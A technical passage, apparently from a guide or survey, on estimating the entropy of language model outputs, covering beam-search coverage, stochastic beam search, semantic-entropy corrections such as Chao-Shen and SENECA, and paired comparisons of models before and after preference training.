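At a branching factor of 1.2, a typical 200-token response has a probability of about $1.2^{-200} \approx 1.5\times10^{-16}$. Beam search finds likelier responses, but they still cover little of the total probability. In the 100-token model from the discussion of min-entropy, each token is one of two options with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. The 1,000 most likely responses together cover 0.06% of the probability, and covering half would take more than eight trillion responses. Even if beam search found the true top 1,000, the lower bound would be 14.9 nats and the renormalised entropy would be below 6.9 nats, compared with a true entropy of 32.5 nats.

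Setting the coverage in advance instead of the number of responses does not help. Boyd, Showalter and colleagues (2022) tried this in *Predictive Querying for Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* to estimate the probability of future events, such as a given token first appearing at step $K$. Their coverage-based beam search keeps the smallest set of partial sequences whose total probability exceeds a threshold. Coverage can only fall during the search, so a constant threshold could force the search to keep nearly every extension after the first step. They suggest lowering the threshold gradually, to $\alpha^{t/K}$ at step $t$. With a final coverage of $\alpha = 0.5$ and ten steps, the thresholds are 0.93, 0.87 and so on down to 0.5.

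The error in an event's estimated probability has a simple bound. The software searches only for sequences in which the event happens, by removing the tokens that would rule it out and rescaling the probabilities of the others. Rescaling can only raise the probability of an allowed sequence, so the search misses at most one minus the coverage, which is the total rescaled probability of the sequences it found. Entropy has no such bound, because a response's NLL has no upper limit. For example, the earlier model that gives a fixed reply 99% of the time, and otherwise samples a long one, has an entropy of 2.06 nats. A set containing only the fixed reply has a coverage of 0.99 but contributes only 0.01 nats.

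Boyd and colleagues left coverage-based search out of their main results because the number of sequences it had to keep grew exponentially with length. Ordinary beam search also did badly at high entropy. Looking only four tokens ahead on GPT-2, with a budget of roughly a thousand passes, beam search had a median relative error of 82%, compared with 13% for random sampling restricted to the event and weighted to correct for the restriction. These are errors in event probabilities, but low coverage, which causes them, also affects entropy estimates.

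A poor search could also cause low coverage. Stahlberg and colleagues ruled this out for their translation and grammar-correction models with an exact search for the $n$ most likely outputs. This method extends their search for the single most likely output. It discards a partial output only when that output is less probable than the $n$-th best complete one found so far. When the search finishes, no other set of $n$ outputs has higher coverage. With a limit of one million passes through the model, the search for the top 100 outputs finished for all the grammar sentences and about 90% of the German-English ones.

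Beam search with $n = 100$ came within 0.001 of the best possible coverage on every task except Finnish-English translation, even though it often missed the most likely translation. Finding the exact top 100 would therefore add almost no coverage. In translation, the probability is spread too widely for the top responses to cover much of it. A beam of 1,000 covered half of the probability for only a tiny fraction of translation sentences, whereas a beam of 10 did so for about three quarters of the sentences in one grammar test set.

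Coverage also tends to be lower where responses vary more. In English-German translation, Stahlberg and colleagues found a rank correlation of −0.53 between the coverage of the top 100 and how much human reference translations of the same sentence differed. An entropy estimate that uses only the found set will therefore tend to miss the most on open-ended prompts, making their entropy look closer to that of other prompts.

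Beam search works well on a long text that a model has memorised. Cooper and colleagues used it to measure how likely a model is to reproduce a 50-token passage of its training data nearly word for word. For one passage of *The Great Gatsby* and Llama 2 7B, a beam search that took about as much computation as 20 random samples gave a lower bound of about 0.01 on this probability. That was 89% of the estimate from 10,000 random samples, while 20 random samples produced no match. The beam search succeeded because a few near-copies accounted for most of this probability. But all near-copies together had only about 1% of the model's total probability, and the entropy also depends on the other 99%.

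### Weighting answers by their beam probability

*Don't Throw Away Your Beams* (Fadeeva, Goloburda et al., 2025) uses renormalised beam probabilities to estimate a different quantity, the average dissimilarity between a model's answer and the other answers it could give. An inference model scores each pair of answers between 0 (same meaning) and 1. The usual estimate weights $M$ random answers equally, while the beam-weighted estimate uses the $M$ answers in a beam and weights each in proportion to its probability.

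The beam-weighted estimate has no random error, but it is biased because it ignores answers outside the beam. If the average dissimilarity is $\mu_S$ inside the beam and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ outside, its error is $(1-m)\,|\mu_S-\mu_{\text{rest}}|$. The typical error of random sampling is $\sigma/\sqrt M$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the dissimilarity of a random answer. The beam is better when

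$$(1-m)\,|\mu_S-\mu_{\text{rest}}| < \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt M}.$$

Fadeeva and colleagues conclude that a coverage above $1-\frac{1}{2\sqrt M}$, or 0.842 for ten answers, guarantees that the beam has a smaller error than the same number of random answers. Their derivation uses an upper bound of 0.5 on the standard deviation $\sigma$, but a guarantee would need a lower bound. Suppose the coverage is 0.85, every answer in the beam has dissimilarity 0 and every other answer has dissimilarity 1. The beam's error is then 0.15, compared with 0.11 for ten random answers. A correct condition is a coverage above $M/(M+1)$, or 0.909 for ten answers. It follows from $\sigma^2 \ge m(1-m)(\mu_S-\mu_{\text{rest}})^2$, where $m$ is the coverage and $\mu_S$ and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ are the mean dissimilarities inside and outside the beam. On TriviaQA with the base version of Gemma 3 4B, 22.7% of questions reached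 0.842, so fewer would reach 0.909.

The experiments suggest that the method still does well below that threshold. They cover six question-answering datasets and use ten answers per question. The score is the prediction-rejection ratio, which measures how much average answer quality improves when the most uncertain answers are discarded. It is 0 for discarding answers at random and 1 for discarding the worst answers first.

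| Model | Random answers | Beam-weighted |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 0.505 | 0.543 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruct | 0.379 | 0.417 |
| Gemma 3 4B, base | 0.630 | 0.650 |
| Gemma 3 4B, instruct | 0.206 | 0.252 |
| Qwen 3 8B, base | 0.477 | 0.478 |
| Qwen 3 8B, instruct | 0.327 | 0.355 |

Some of the gains are smaller than the reported margins of error, which range from about 0.02 to 0.07. But Fadeeva and colleagues also tested four related measures on each model, and the beam version scored at least as high as the random one in all 30 comparisons.

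The advantage of beam search over random sampling shrinks as answers get longer. On TriviaQA, about 30% to 50% of randomly sampled answers were duplicates when answers had two to four tokens, compared with about 17% at eight tokens or more. The gain from beam search became negligible at about seven tokens.

These results do not show that a beam gives accurate entropies. Dissimilarity can't exceed 1, so the missing 1% of responses can change its average by at most 0.01, but there is no such limit on how much they can contribute to entropy.

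### Sampling only the rest

The exact contribution of a found set can be combined with random samples from outside it. Draw $M$ responses from the model's distribution with the set $S$ removed, and compute

$$\hat H = C_S + (1-m)\,\frac1M\sum_{j=1}^{M} -\log p\big(y^{(j)}\mid x\big), \qquad y^{(j)}\notin S.$$

The formula uses the original probabilities, without rescaling. The second term has an expected value equal to the contribution of the remaining responses, so the estimate is unbiased. Its standard error is $(1-m)$ times the standard deviation of the NLL among those responses, divided by $\sqrt M$. With $M=1$, this is the sum-and-sample estimator.

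Sum-and-sample works very well on the model with the fixed reply. Eight ordinary samples contain no long reply 92% of the time, and their average is then 0.01 nats instead of 2.06. If the NLLs of the long replies have a standard deviation of 15 nats, sum-and-sample has a standard error of 0.15 nats when it samples a single long reply.

Drawing that long reply by sampling from the full model and rejecting the fixed reply would take 100 draws on average. Boyd and colleagues avoid rejections by storing the next-token distributions that the beam search computed. They set the probability of the last step of each found response to zero and rescale the probabilities back along the tree. With A1 and A2 removed from the toy model, A has no continuations left, so the first token is always B. In their tests on four datasets, a hybrid built this way gave lower errors than beam search or sampling alone.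 The tests used small recurrent models of data such as app use and online course activity.

When coverage is close to zero, as it is for most long responses, the formula reduces to the sample average and the beam search wastes computation.

### Sampling without replacement

Random sampling can return the same response several times, and beam search always returns the same set. Kool, van Hoof and Welling (2019), in *Stochastic Beams and Where to Find Them*, combine the two in stochastic beam search, which draws $k$ different responses at random and weights each one to correct for how it was chosen.

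The method uses Gumbel noise, which is $-\log(-\log U)$ for a random number $U$ between 0 and 1. If one adds independent Gumbel noise to the log-probability of every response, the response with the highest noisy score is a random draw from the model. The $k$ responses with the highest scores are a sample without replacement, as if one had repeatedly drawn a response, removed it and rescaled the remaining probabilities until $k$ were drawn.

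Nobody can add noise to every possible response, but the search can generate the noise as it goes. The highest noisy score among all responses that start with a given text has a simple distribution: the log-probability of that text plus Gumbel noise. The search therefore draws a score $G$ for the empty text first. For each possible next token $i$, it draws a provisional score $g_i$ (the log-probability of the extended text plus fresh noise), and then adjusts these scores so that the highest of them equals $G$:

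$$\tilde g_i = -\log\big(e^{-G} - e^{-Z} + e^{-g_i}\big), \qquad Z = \max_i g_i.$$

At every position, the search keeps the $k$ partial responses with the highest adjusted scores. This never drops a response that belongs in the final set. The adjusted score of a partial response is the highest score of any full response it can lead to. If $k$ others have higher adjusted scores, each of them leads to at least one response that scores higher than any the dropped one could lead to. Ordinary beam search lacks this guarantee because it ranks partial responses by probability, which is a sum over their continuations, so a high value may come from many unlikely responses.

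A response can appear in the sample only once, however probable it is. Compared with ordinary random draws, the sample therefore gives likely responses too small a share and unlikely ones too large a share, and the estimate needs weights to correct this. Let $\kappa$ be the highest noisy score that did not make it into the sample. (In practice, the search keeps one extra response to find it.) The chance that a response's noisy score exceeds this threshold is

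$$q_\kappa(y) = 1-\exp\!\big(-p(y\mid x)\,e^{-\kappa}\big),$$

and the entropy estimate is

$$\hat H = \sum_{y\in S}\frac{p(y\mid x)}{q_\kappa(y)}\,\big(-\log p(y\mid x)\big).$$

A likely response is almost sure to be in the sample, so its weight is close to its probability. An unlikely response gets a weight larger than its probability because it also represents similarly unlikely responses that the sample missed. Suppose the toy model returns A1 and B1 with $\kappa = -1.609$. Their chances of exceeding the threshold are 0.865 and 0.393, their weights are 0.463 and 0.254, and the entropy estimate is 1.01 nats.

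This estimate is unbiased but noisy, partly because the weights don't sum to one. Dividing the estimate by their total, 0.717, gives 1.41 nats, closer to the true 1.609. The normalised version has some bias but much lower variance, and Kool and colleagues recommend it.

Normalising is essential for long responses. Their probabilities are all tiny, so $q_\kappa(y)$ is close to $p(y\mid x)\,e^{-\kappa}$ and every response has almost the same weight, $e^{\kappa}$. The normalised estimate is therefore close to the ordinary sample average. Without normalising, the randomness of the threshold alone would give a relative error of about $1/\sqrt{k-1}$ for $k$ weighted responses. With eight responses and an entropy of 100 nats, the error would be about 38 nats.

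### The translation experiments

Kool and colleagues tested the entropy estimate on an English-French translation model. They took three sentences from a standard test set, used sample sizes from 1 to 250 and temperatures of 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, and repeated each random estimate 100 times. The normalised estimate had significantly lower variance than the sample average at temperatures below 0.5, and the two were similar at 0.5. They plot the entropies but give no table of values, so the size of the gain is hard to state precisely.

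One would expect this pattern if the gain comes from avoiding duplicates, which become rarer as the temperature rises. The experiment did not include temperature 1, the setting that shows how preference training changed the model's own distribution. It also tested only three sentences, which is too few to show how often the method helps.

*Conditional Poisson Stochastic Beam Search* (Meister, Amini and colleagues, 2021) proposes another way to randomise the search. At each position, the method draws a set of $k$ partial responses with probability proportional to the product of their weights. A partial response with probability $p$ has weight $p/(1-p)$, so its chance of selection is roughly $p$. As the temperature of these weights approaches zero, the method becomes ordinary beam search.

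The correction is harder here because a response's chance of ending up in the final set is a sum over every sequence of sets that could have led to its inclusion. Meister and colleagues estimate this chance by rerunning the search with the response forced to stay in the set and multiplying its selection chances at each position. This estimate is unbiased, but the entropy formula divides by it, which introduces bias.

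They also tested the method on an English-French model, comparing each estimate with the average of 50 runs of 200 ordinary samples each. Overall, their estimator was more efficient than stochastic beam search and sum-and-sample, especially at low temperatures. For entropy, however, both stochastic searches were more biased at higher temperatures, where ordinary sampling already works well.

Neither paper tests a preference-trained chat model. Preference training often makes short answers very predictable, so sampling without replacement could help there, but its advantage should disappear on long responses. Before implementing either method, a trainer can check whether it would help by counting exact duplicates among ordinary samples. If eight samples per prompt are nearly always all different, sampling without replacement can offer little improvement.

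## Estimating entropy over distinct answers or meanings

Semantic entropy is the entropy over distinct answers or meanings. Estimating it requires the probability of each group of equivalent responses, which can't be read directly from the model because each group includes wordings that haven't been sampled. The usual approach is to draw $n$ responses, sort them into groups and count the responses in each group. This introduces a bias that the estimators based on exact log-probabilities do not have.

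### Why counting underestimates entropy

If $n_g$ of the $n$ responses fall into group $g$, the plug-in estimate treats $n_g/n$ as the group's probability:

$$\hat H_{\text{plug}} = -\sum_g \frac{n_g}{n}\log\frac{n_g}{n}.$$

Suppose a model gives two answers equally often, so its true entropy is 0.693 nats, and a trainer estimates that entropy from two sampled responses. The estimate is zero if the responses agree and 0.693 nats if they differ. These outcomes are equally likely, so the average estimate is 0.347 nats, half the true value.

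Arora, Meister and Cotterell (2022), in *Estimating the Entropy of Linguistic Distributions*, prove that the plug-in estimate does not exceed the true entropy on average. The observed frequencies are right on average, but $-p\log p$ is concave, so random errors in $p$ lower its average. The expected shortfall equals the average KL divergence from the observed frequencies to the true probabilities.

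In small samples, most of the underestimate comes from groups that the sample missed, according to *Partitioning the Sample Space for a More Precise Shannon Entropy Estimation* (2025). A group with no responses has an estimated frequency of zero, so it adds nothing to the entropy sum. With ten responses, the estimate cannot exceed $\log n$ = 2.30 nats, but a question with 50 equally likely answers has an entropy of 3.91 nats.

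A small sample can miss answers even when there are far fewer than 50 distinct ones. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025) uses a simple model in which the $r$-th most common group has a probability proportional to $1/r$. With five groups, ten responses miss the rarest one 40% of the time.

### Correcting for unseen groups

Say that ten responses fall into groups of 5, 2, 1, 1 and 1. The plug-in estimate is 1.36 nats.

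The Miller-Madow correction adds the leading term of the bias. With $k$ groups in the sample,

$$\hat H_{\text{MM}} = \hat H_{\text{plug}} + \frac{k-1}{2n},$$

which gives 1.36 + 4/20 = 1.56 nats. Strictly, $k$ should be the number of groups the model can produce. Nobody knows that number, so people use the number they found, and the correction is then too small when many groups are missing.

Good-Turing coverage estimates how much probability the sample has found. Let $f_1$ be the number of singletons, meaning groups that contain exactly one response. Then

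$$\hat C = 1-\frac{f_1}{n}.$$

To see why, suppose each response in turn had been drawn last. It would have opened a new group exactly when it is a singleton. Three of the ten responses are singletons, so the next response has roughly a 30% chance of opening a new group, and the estimated coverage is 0.7. McCabe and Huang (2026) note in *SENECA* that the bias of this estimate is at most $1/n$. Its random error is a bigger problem. They cite a worst-case mean squared error of at least about $0.608/n$, which for ten responses is a typical error of 0.25.

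Dividing the number of observed groups by the coverage gives an estimate of the total, here 5/0.7 = 7.1. This assumes that unseen groups are about as likely as the observed ones, but they are usually rarer. If a model gives one answer 90% of the time and 100 others 0.1% of the time each, a typical sample of ten has a group of nine and one singleton. The formula then gives 2.2 groups instead of 101.

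The Chao-Shen estimator, which ecologists use to measure the diversity of species, adjusts the entropy in two steps. It scales every frequency down by the coverage, to $\tilde p_g = \hat C\,n_g/n$, and then divides each group's contribution by the chance that a group of that size turns up at all in $n$ responses:

$$\hat H_{\text{CS}} = -\sum_g \frac{\tilde p_g\log\tilde p_g}{1-(1-\tilde p_g)^n}.$$

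In the example, the scaled probabilities are 0.35, 0.14 and three times 0.07. A group with probability 0.07 appears in 52% of samples of ten, so dividing by that chance of appearing nearly doubles each singleton's contribution, from 0.186 to 0.361 nats. The total is 1.81 nats, or 6.1 effective groups, compared with 3.9 for the plug-in estimate. Most of the increase comes from the division, since the same formula without the scaling, called the Horvitz-Thompson estimator, gives 1.77 nats.

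### When every response is different

If all ten responses fall into different groups, the estimated coverage is zero, so the estimated number of groups is 10/0 and each term of the Chao-Shen formula is $0\log 0$ divided by 0. Arora and colleagues avoid this by counting one fewer singleton, which makes the coverage 0.1. The table compares the worked example with a sample that has a single coincidence and a sample that has none. Another correction, the jackknife, extrapolates from how much the plug-in estimate changes when one response is left out.

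| Estimate | 5, 2, 1, 1, 1 | 2 and eight singletons | Ten singletons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plug-in (nats) | 1.36 | 2.16 | 2.30 |
| Miller-Madow (nats) | 1.56 | 2.56 | 2.75 |
| Jackknife (nats) | 1.72 | 2.97 | 3.25 |
| Chao-Shen (nats) | 1.81 | 3.81 | 4.82 with the workaround |
| Number of groups | 7.1 | 45 | undefined |

The figures in the last column depend only on the number of samples. Ten samples are all different 38% of the time for a model with 50 equally likely answers, and almost always for a model with a million, but the Chao-Shen estimate is 4.82 nats in both cases. If two of the ten answers match, the estimate drops by a full nat, so it is very noisy in this range.

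Ten responses that fall into ten different groups set a lower limit on the number of groups. If the model had 18 or fewer groups, ten responses would all land in different ones less than 5% of the time, whatever the groups' probabilities. The sample sets no comparable upper limit.

### Which correction to use

Arora and colleagues compared the plug-in estimate with six alternatives. With ten samples from simulated distributions, the best estimator depended on the number of categories. When they drew the category probabilities at random, Miller-Madow had the lowest mean squared error with 5 categories, the jackknife with 10, and Chao-Shen with 100 or 1,000.

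They also tested word frequencies in five languages, with samples of at least 100 words. Horvitz-Thompson had the lowest error in four languages at 100 words and in all five at 1,000. NSB, a Bayesian estimator named after Nemenman, Shafee and Bialek, was best at 10,000 words. The paper recommends Chao-Shen when data are very scarce, but this advice fits its simulation results better than its word-frequency results. The simulations are closer to the situation of a trainer with ten responses per prompt.

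McCabe and Huang ran a larger test at exactly ten samples, with 72 distributions over 2 to 50 groups. Averaged over their eight families of distributions, the typical errors (root mean squared) in nats were:

| Estimator | 10 groups or fewer | More than 10 groups |
|---|---|---|
| Plug-in | 0.35 | 1.18 |
| Chao-Shen | 0.29 | 0.69 |
| SENECA | 0.28 | 0.52 |

SENECA, their own method, replaces the Good-Turing coverage. It looks for a missing probability $m$ that agrees with itself. Assume that the groups in the sample have probabilities $(1-m)\,n_g/n$ and that $\nu$ unseen groups share $m$ equally. The probability that a fresh sample of $n$ would miss, on average, should then also be $m$:

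$$m=\sum_g (1-m)\frac{n_g}{n}\Big(1-(1-m)\frac{n_g}{n}\Big)^{n} + m\Big(1-\frac m\nu\Big)^{n}.$$

With two unseen groups, the worked example gives $m = 0.20$ and an entropy of 1.80 nats, almost the same as Chao-Shen.

Chao-Shen's errors come mostly from variance, while the plug-in estimate's come mostly from bias. When a trainer reports an average over hundreds of prompts, the averaging reduces random error but not bias. Chao-Shen should therefore compare better with the other estimators on averages than it does in this table, where every error is for a single distribution.

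### The hybrid estimator

McCabe and colleagues wanted a correction that still works when every response is a singleton. Their hybrid estimator takes a second count of groups from a graph, in which an inference model scores how strongly each pair of responses entail each other. If $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_n$ are the eigenvalues of the graph's normalised Laplacian (a matrix that describes how its points connect), the count is

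$$U = \sum_{i=1}^n \max(0,\,1-\lambda_i).$$

When the responses split into separate groups, $U$ is the number of groups. When some pairs partly entail each other, $U$ falls between whole numbers. The hybrid count $\hat S$ is the larger of $U$ and the Good-Turing count, or $U$ if all responses are singletons. The hybrid entropy is given by the Chao-Shen formula with $k/\hat S$ in place of the coverage.

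$U$ can't exceed the number of responses, which limits how much the hybrid can change the estimate. In the worked example, the hybrid gives between 1.81 and 1.84 nats for any graph. For ten singletons, it gives about 3.5 nats for any $U$ between 5 and 10. This avoids the division by zero, but the estimate is still about the same whether there are 50 possible answers or a million.

To test it, McCabe and colleagues sampled five instruction-tuned models with 3.8 to 12 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Phi families, at temperature 1. The questions came from HotpotQA, SQuAD 2.0, the biomedical set BioASQ, and POTATO, a new set of 131 questions with many acceptable answers (one asks for a piece by Beethoven). They compared estimates from ten responses with a reference value from 100. Averaged over the five models, the mean squared errors were:

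| Dataset | Plug-in | Chao-Shen | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 0.89 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| POTATO | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.47 |
| BioASQ | 1.79 | 1.08 | 0.77 |

The hybrid had the lowest error for every model on every dataset. On BioASQ, the typical error fell from 1.3 nats to 0.9. The reference is itself a plug-in estimate, so it is probably too low for questions whose responses vary the most. However, each additional batch of ten responses added little information well before the hundredth response.

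The hybrid sometimes overestimates entropy. For three POTATO questions, Gemma-3 very rarely gave a second answer, but did so within the first ten responses. If an answer with probability 0.01 appears once in ten responses, Chao-Shen gives 0.53 nats and the plug-in estimate is 0.33, while the true entropy is 0.06.

The gains in detecting wrong answers are less certain. McCabe and colleagues ranked eleven methods by AUROC, and the 95% range for the hybrid entropy was fourth to fifth place. Two of the four group counts did at least as well, with $U$ between first and third and the hybrid count between first and fourth. The plug-in and Chao-Shen entropies, the plain number of groups and the Good-Turing count all fell between seventh and eleventh. Ties may explain part of $U$'s lead over the plug-in entropy. When all ten responses to a question form one group, the plug-in entropy is zero, so it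 can't rank such questions against each other, but $U$ still varies a little among them.

*Mind the Unseen Mass* (Pan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes and tests a related estimator, SHADE, which combines a modified Good-Turing count with a different count from the graph. With five responses, SHADE had a mean AUROC of 0.694 for error detection, compared with 0.671 for the plug-in entropy. With ten, SHADE stayed at 0.694 and the plug-in entropy rose to 0.705. These results are hard to trust in detail because the paper also reports only 0.649 with ten responses for discrete semantic entropy, which is by definition the plug-in estimator. In McCabe and Huang's tests, Chao-Shen, SENECA and three other corrected estimators differed by at most 0.00055 in overall AUROC, so error detection is evidently a poor way to choose among corrections. The estimators' errors in nats are a better guide for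 a trainer who wants to know how much variety is left.

### Using response probabilities inside groups

When log-probabilities are available, semantic entropy is usually computed by weighting each sampled response by its probability, adding up the weights in each group, and normalising. This counts probability twice, because random sampling already favours likely responses. Suppose one answer has a single wording with probability 0.5 and another has five wordings with probability 0.1 each. The true semantic entropy is 0.69 nats, but with many samples the ratio of the weighted shares approaches $0.5^2$ to $5\times0.1^2$, or 5 to 1, and the estimate approaches 0.45 nats. Including each distinct wording only once in the sum removes this error, and the estimate is exact once all six wordings have turned up.

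People often use the average probability per token instead. That makes the weights nearly equal, so the result should be close to plain counting. Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025) tested both kinds of weights in *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, with three models and four question sets. With five responses, the average AUROC was 0.765 for counting, 0.765 for per-token weights and 0.745 for full probabilities.

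Ciosek and colleagues propose a sounder use of the same numbers. The distinct wordings in a group set a floor under the group's probability:

$$p(g\mid x)\;\ge\sum_{\text{distinct } y \text{ found in } g} p(y\mid x).$$

If the two sampled responses are "1989" with probability 0.6 and "In 1989" with probability 0.25, the group containing both has a probability of at least 0.85. The counts alone (two out of two) don't establish this, because both samples would fall in the group a quarter of the time even if its true probability were 0.5.

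Their estimator starts from a Dirichlet prior, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a set of probabilities. It updates the prior with the counts, rules out every set that puts a probability below its floor, and averages the entropy over the remaining sets. With two responses, its average AUROC was 0.749, compared with 0.677 for counting. With five, the averages were 0.781 and 0.765, respectively. Overall, the method needed 41% fewer responses to detect errors equally well.

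The entropy estimate can depend heavily on how many groups the prior assumes. For the earlier counts of 5, 2, 1, 1 and 1, ignoring the floors and treating all sets of probabilities as equally plausible beforehand, the expected entropy is 1.60 nats with 7 possible groups and 3.44 nats with 50. Ciosek and colleagues learn the likely number of groups from 200 training questions of the same kind. Preference training may change that number, so a prior learned on the original model could be wrong for the trained one.

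The floors help only when responses are short, because the probabilities of ten long responses add up to practically zero.

### When the grouping is wrong

All of these estimators assume the groups are correct. If the inference model fails to match two paraphrases, it creates singletons, and the corrections then magnify the error. Suppose ten responses all mean the same thing, but the model puts two of them in groups of their own. The true entropy could be zero, but the plug-in estimate is 0.64 nats. Chao-Shen gives 1.00 because it uses the two singletons to estimate the probability of unseen groups. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) treats its curves of $f_1/n$ as upper bounds for the same reason, since its grouping keeps some paraphrases apart.

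To measure how often this happens, McCabe and colleagues had a person group 100 GPT-4o-mini responses to each POTATO question by meaning. On questions where the person saw only one meaning, the inference model agreed with the person on about 89% of pairs. If the errors come from single responses wrongly separated from the rest, that is about one such response for every two samples of ten. One in a sample of ten is enough to produce a Chao-Shen estimate of 0.53 nats.

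Grouping responses with different meanings together lowers the entropy estimate. To save time, the standard procedure compares each new response with only one member of each existing group. *Addressing Uncertainty in LLMs to Enhance Reliability in Generative AI* (2024) suggests that this is why unrelated responses sometimes end up together, and compares each response with all the members instead.

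Sometimes more than one grouping is correct. In a study of medical questions, *Calibrated?* (2026) used GPT-5-mini to group answers that named the same drug or the same class of drug. Grouping by drug alone would be just as reasonable, and the entropy would be the same or higher. Two models' entropies are comparable only if the trainer uses the same grouping instructions for both.

Long responses are harder still, because they make several claims at once. If a response contains ten independent claims and the model has two equally likely versions of each, there are 1,024 possible combinations, and ten responses will all differ 96% of the time. An extra detail also separates two responses that otherwise agree, since the shorter one no longer entails the longer. *Beyond Semantic Entropy* (Nguyen, Payani and Mirzasoleiman, 2025) found that semantic entropy becomes less effective as answers get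 longer, even when they are single sentences, and uses degrees of similarity instead of separate groups. Another option is to group the responses separately for each claim. Each claim's entropy is then easy to estimate, and the sum is an upper limit on the entropy of the combinations.

### How many responses to draw

A trainer can use the singleton count to choose how many responses to sample per prompt. One way is to start with ten responses to each of about a hundred pilot prompts, compute the average of $f_1/n$, and keep doubling the number of responses until the average is at most 0.1. At 0.1, about 10% of the probability is still unseen on the average prompt. For a prompt with exactly that much unseen, the missing groups contribute at least $0.1\log 10 = 0.23$ nats to the entropy, so a trainer who needs to detect smaller differences should set a lower threshold.

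In the worked example, three of the 10 responses are singletons, a share of 0.3, so a set of prompts like it would need more responses. If the number of singletons stayed at three, the share would be 0.15 at 20 responses and 0.075 at 40, where sampling could stop. The computation needed for grouping grows faster than the sample, because the number of pairs rises from 45 at 10 responses to 780 at 40.

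It is better to use the pilot to choose one number of responses for every prompt and model than to decide separately for each prompt when to stop sampling. If a prompt happened to produce few singletons early on, sampling would stop too soon and the entropy estimate would be too low. Before increasing the number of responses, the trainer should also read some of the singletons, because a paraphrase that the inference model failed to match is counted as a rare answer.

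If more than half of 40 responses are still singletons, doubling the sample again is unlikely to help. McCabe and Huang cite a theoretical minimum of $S/\log S$ samples to count $S$ groups reliably, and ten responses meet that minimum only when there are at most 35 groups. For open-ended prompts with more groups than that, entropy over wordings is the better measure because it has unbiased estimators.

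## Comparing a model before and after preference training

An estimate of any type of entropy for a single model is hard to interpret because it depends on the prompts, temperature and length cap as well as on training. The effects of the prompts and settings largely cancel when the trainer runs the model before and after training on the same prompts with the same settings, then measures how the response entropy changed for each prompt.

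### A paired comparison

The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose prompts that neither model trained on, and fix the temperature, truncation, length cap and prompt format.
2. Draw fresh responses to every prompt from each model, the same number from both.
3. Estimate each model's entropy on each prompt with the same estimator.
4. Subtract the earlier model's estimate from the later one's, prompt by prompt.
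5. Average the differences, and compute the uncertainty from how much they vary between prompts.

The effect of preference training should be measured against the SFT checkpoint that the training started from. A comparison with the base model also includes the effect of SFT, and usually a change of prompt format. *LLM Probability Concentration*, for example, uses official chat templates for aligned models only. The opening of a response can greatly affect the entropy of what follows. In one of the paper's experiments, the base model Llama-3-70B wrote most of each response, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct supplied a word wherever the base model's confidence was low. Most of these words came early, and the branching factor fell rapidly after them. Some of a base model's entropy may therefore reflect uncertainty over what kind of text follows the prompt.

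The following made-up case has only eight prompts, to keep the arithmetic visible. All figures are in nats.

| Prompt | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 8 | −4 |
| 2 | 25 | 27 | +2 |
| 3 | 31 | 22 | −9 |
| 4 | 44 | 39 | −5 |
| 5 | 58 | 44 | −14 |
| 6 | 73 | 70 | −3 |
| 7 | 90 | 73 | −17 |
| 8 | 115 | 101 | −14 |
| Mean | 56 | 48 | −8 |
| Standard deviation | 35.0 | 31.0 | 6.6 |

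If the trainer ignores the pairing, the two means have standard errors of 12.4 and 11.0 nats, and their difference has a standard error of $\sqrt{12.4^2+11.0^2} = 16.5$, so a fall of 8 nats could easily be chance. If the trainer instead uses the change on each prompt, the mean of the eight changes has a standard error of $6.6/\sqrt8 = 2.3$, which gives a 95% interval of −13.5 to −2.5 (using 2.36 standard errors instead of the usual 1.96 because there are only eight prompts). An unpaired comparison would need about 50 times as many prompts to be as precise.

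Pairing works because a prompt with high entropy under one model tends to have high entropy under the other. The correlation in the table is 0.99. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the general formula for scores on a benchmark, and it applies equally to entropies:

$$\mathrm{Var}_{\text{paired}} = \mathrm{Var}_{\text{unpaired}} - \frac{2\,\mathrm{Cov}(x_A, x_B)}{n},$$

where $x_A$ and $x_B$ are the two models' true values on a prompt. If these values have equal variances, no sampling noise and a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance. (Miller's own example with these assumptions reduces it by only a third, apparently through an arithmetic slip.)

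Sampling noise does not cancel, since the two models' responses are independent. With $m$ responses per prompt from each model, the variance of a measured change is

$$s^2 = \sigma_\Delta^2 + \frac{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2}{m},$$

where $\sigma_\Delta^2$ is the variance of the true change across prompts, and $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the one-sample variances within a prompt. To have an 80% chance of detecting an average change of $\delta$ at the 5% level, a trainer needs about $7.85\,s^2/\delta^2$ prompts. Suppose the true change has a standard deviation of 5 nats and single NLLs have one of 10, as in the earlier budget example. Detecting a change of 1 nat then takes about 590 prompts with four responses each, or 1,770 prompts with one.

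Lowering the temperature to reduce noise is a mistake. Miller advises against it even when measuring accuracy, because it can turn noise within questions into differences between questions, which resampling cannot remove. A lower temperature also changes the entropy that the trainer set out to measure.

### Bootstrapping over prompts

A bootstrap estimates uncertainty by resampling the data. In the example, the software draws eight prompts with replacement from the original eight, keeps each prompt's two estimates together, and averages the changes. It repeats this thousands of times and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the averages.

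The standard error formula is enough for a plain average, and Miller considers a bootstrap unnecessary unless the estimator or the sampling scheme is complicated. Entropy comparisons often involve a complicated estimator. For example, if the trainer divides total entropy by total length, the change in entropy per token is a difference between two ratios. The bootstrap handles this by recomputing both ratios from each resampled set of prompts. Its intervals are slightly too narrow when there are few prompts (a standard error of 2.2 instead of 2.3 in the example), but the difference is negligible with hundreds.

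The software has to resample whole prompts, each with all its responses. *evalci* (2026), which describes a Python library for comparing language models, does this when a question has repeated responses, because treating them as independent understates the standard error. *LLM Probability Concentration* reports branching factors of 1.28 for Llama-3-70B-Instruct and 1.31 for its base version on 200 science questions, and calls such differences significant because 100 bootstrap runs varied by only about 0.01. Those runs appear to resample the responses to each question while keeping the questions fixed. If so, they support a claim about those 200 questions but leave out the uncertainty about how the results would differ on other questions.

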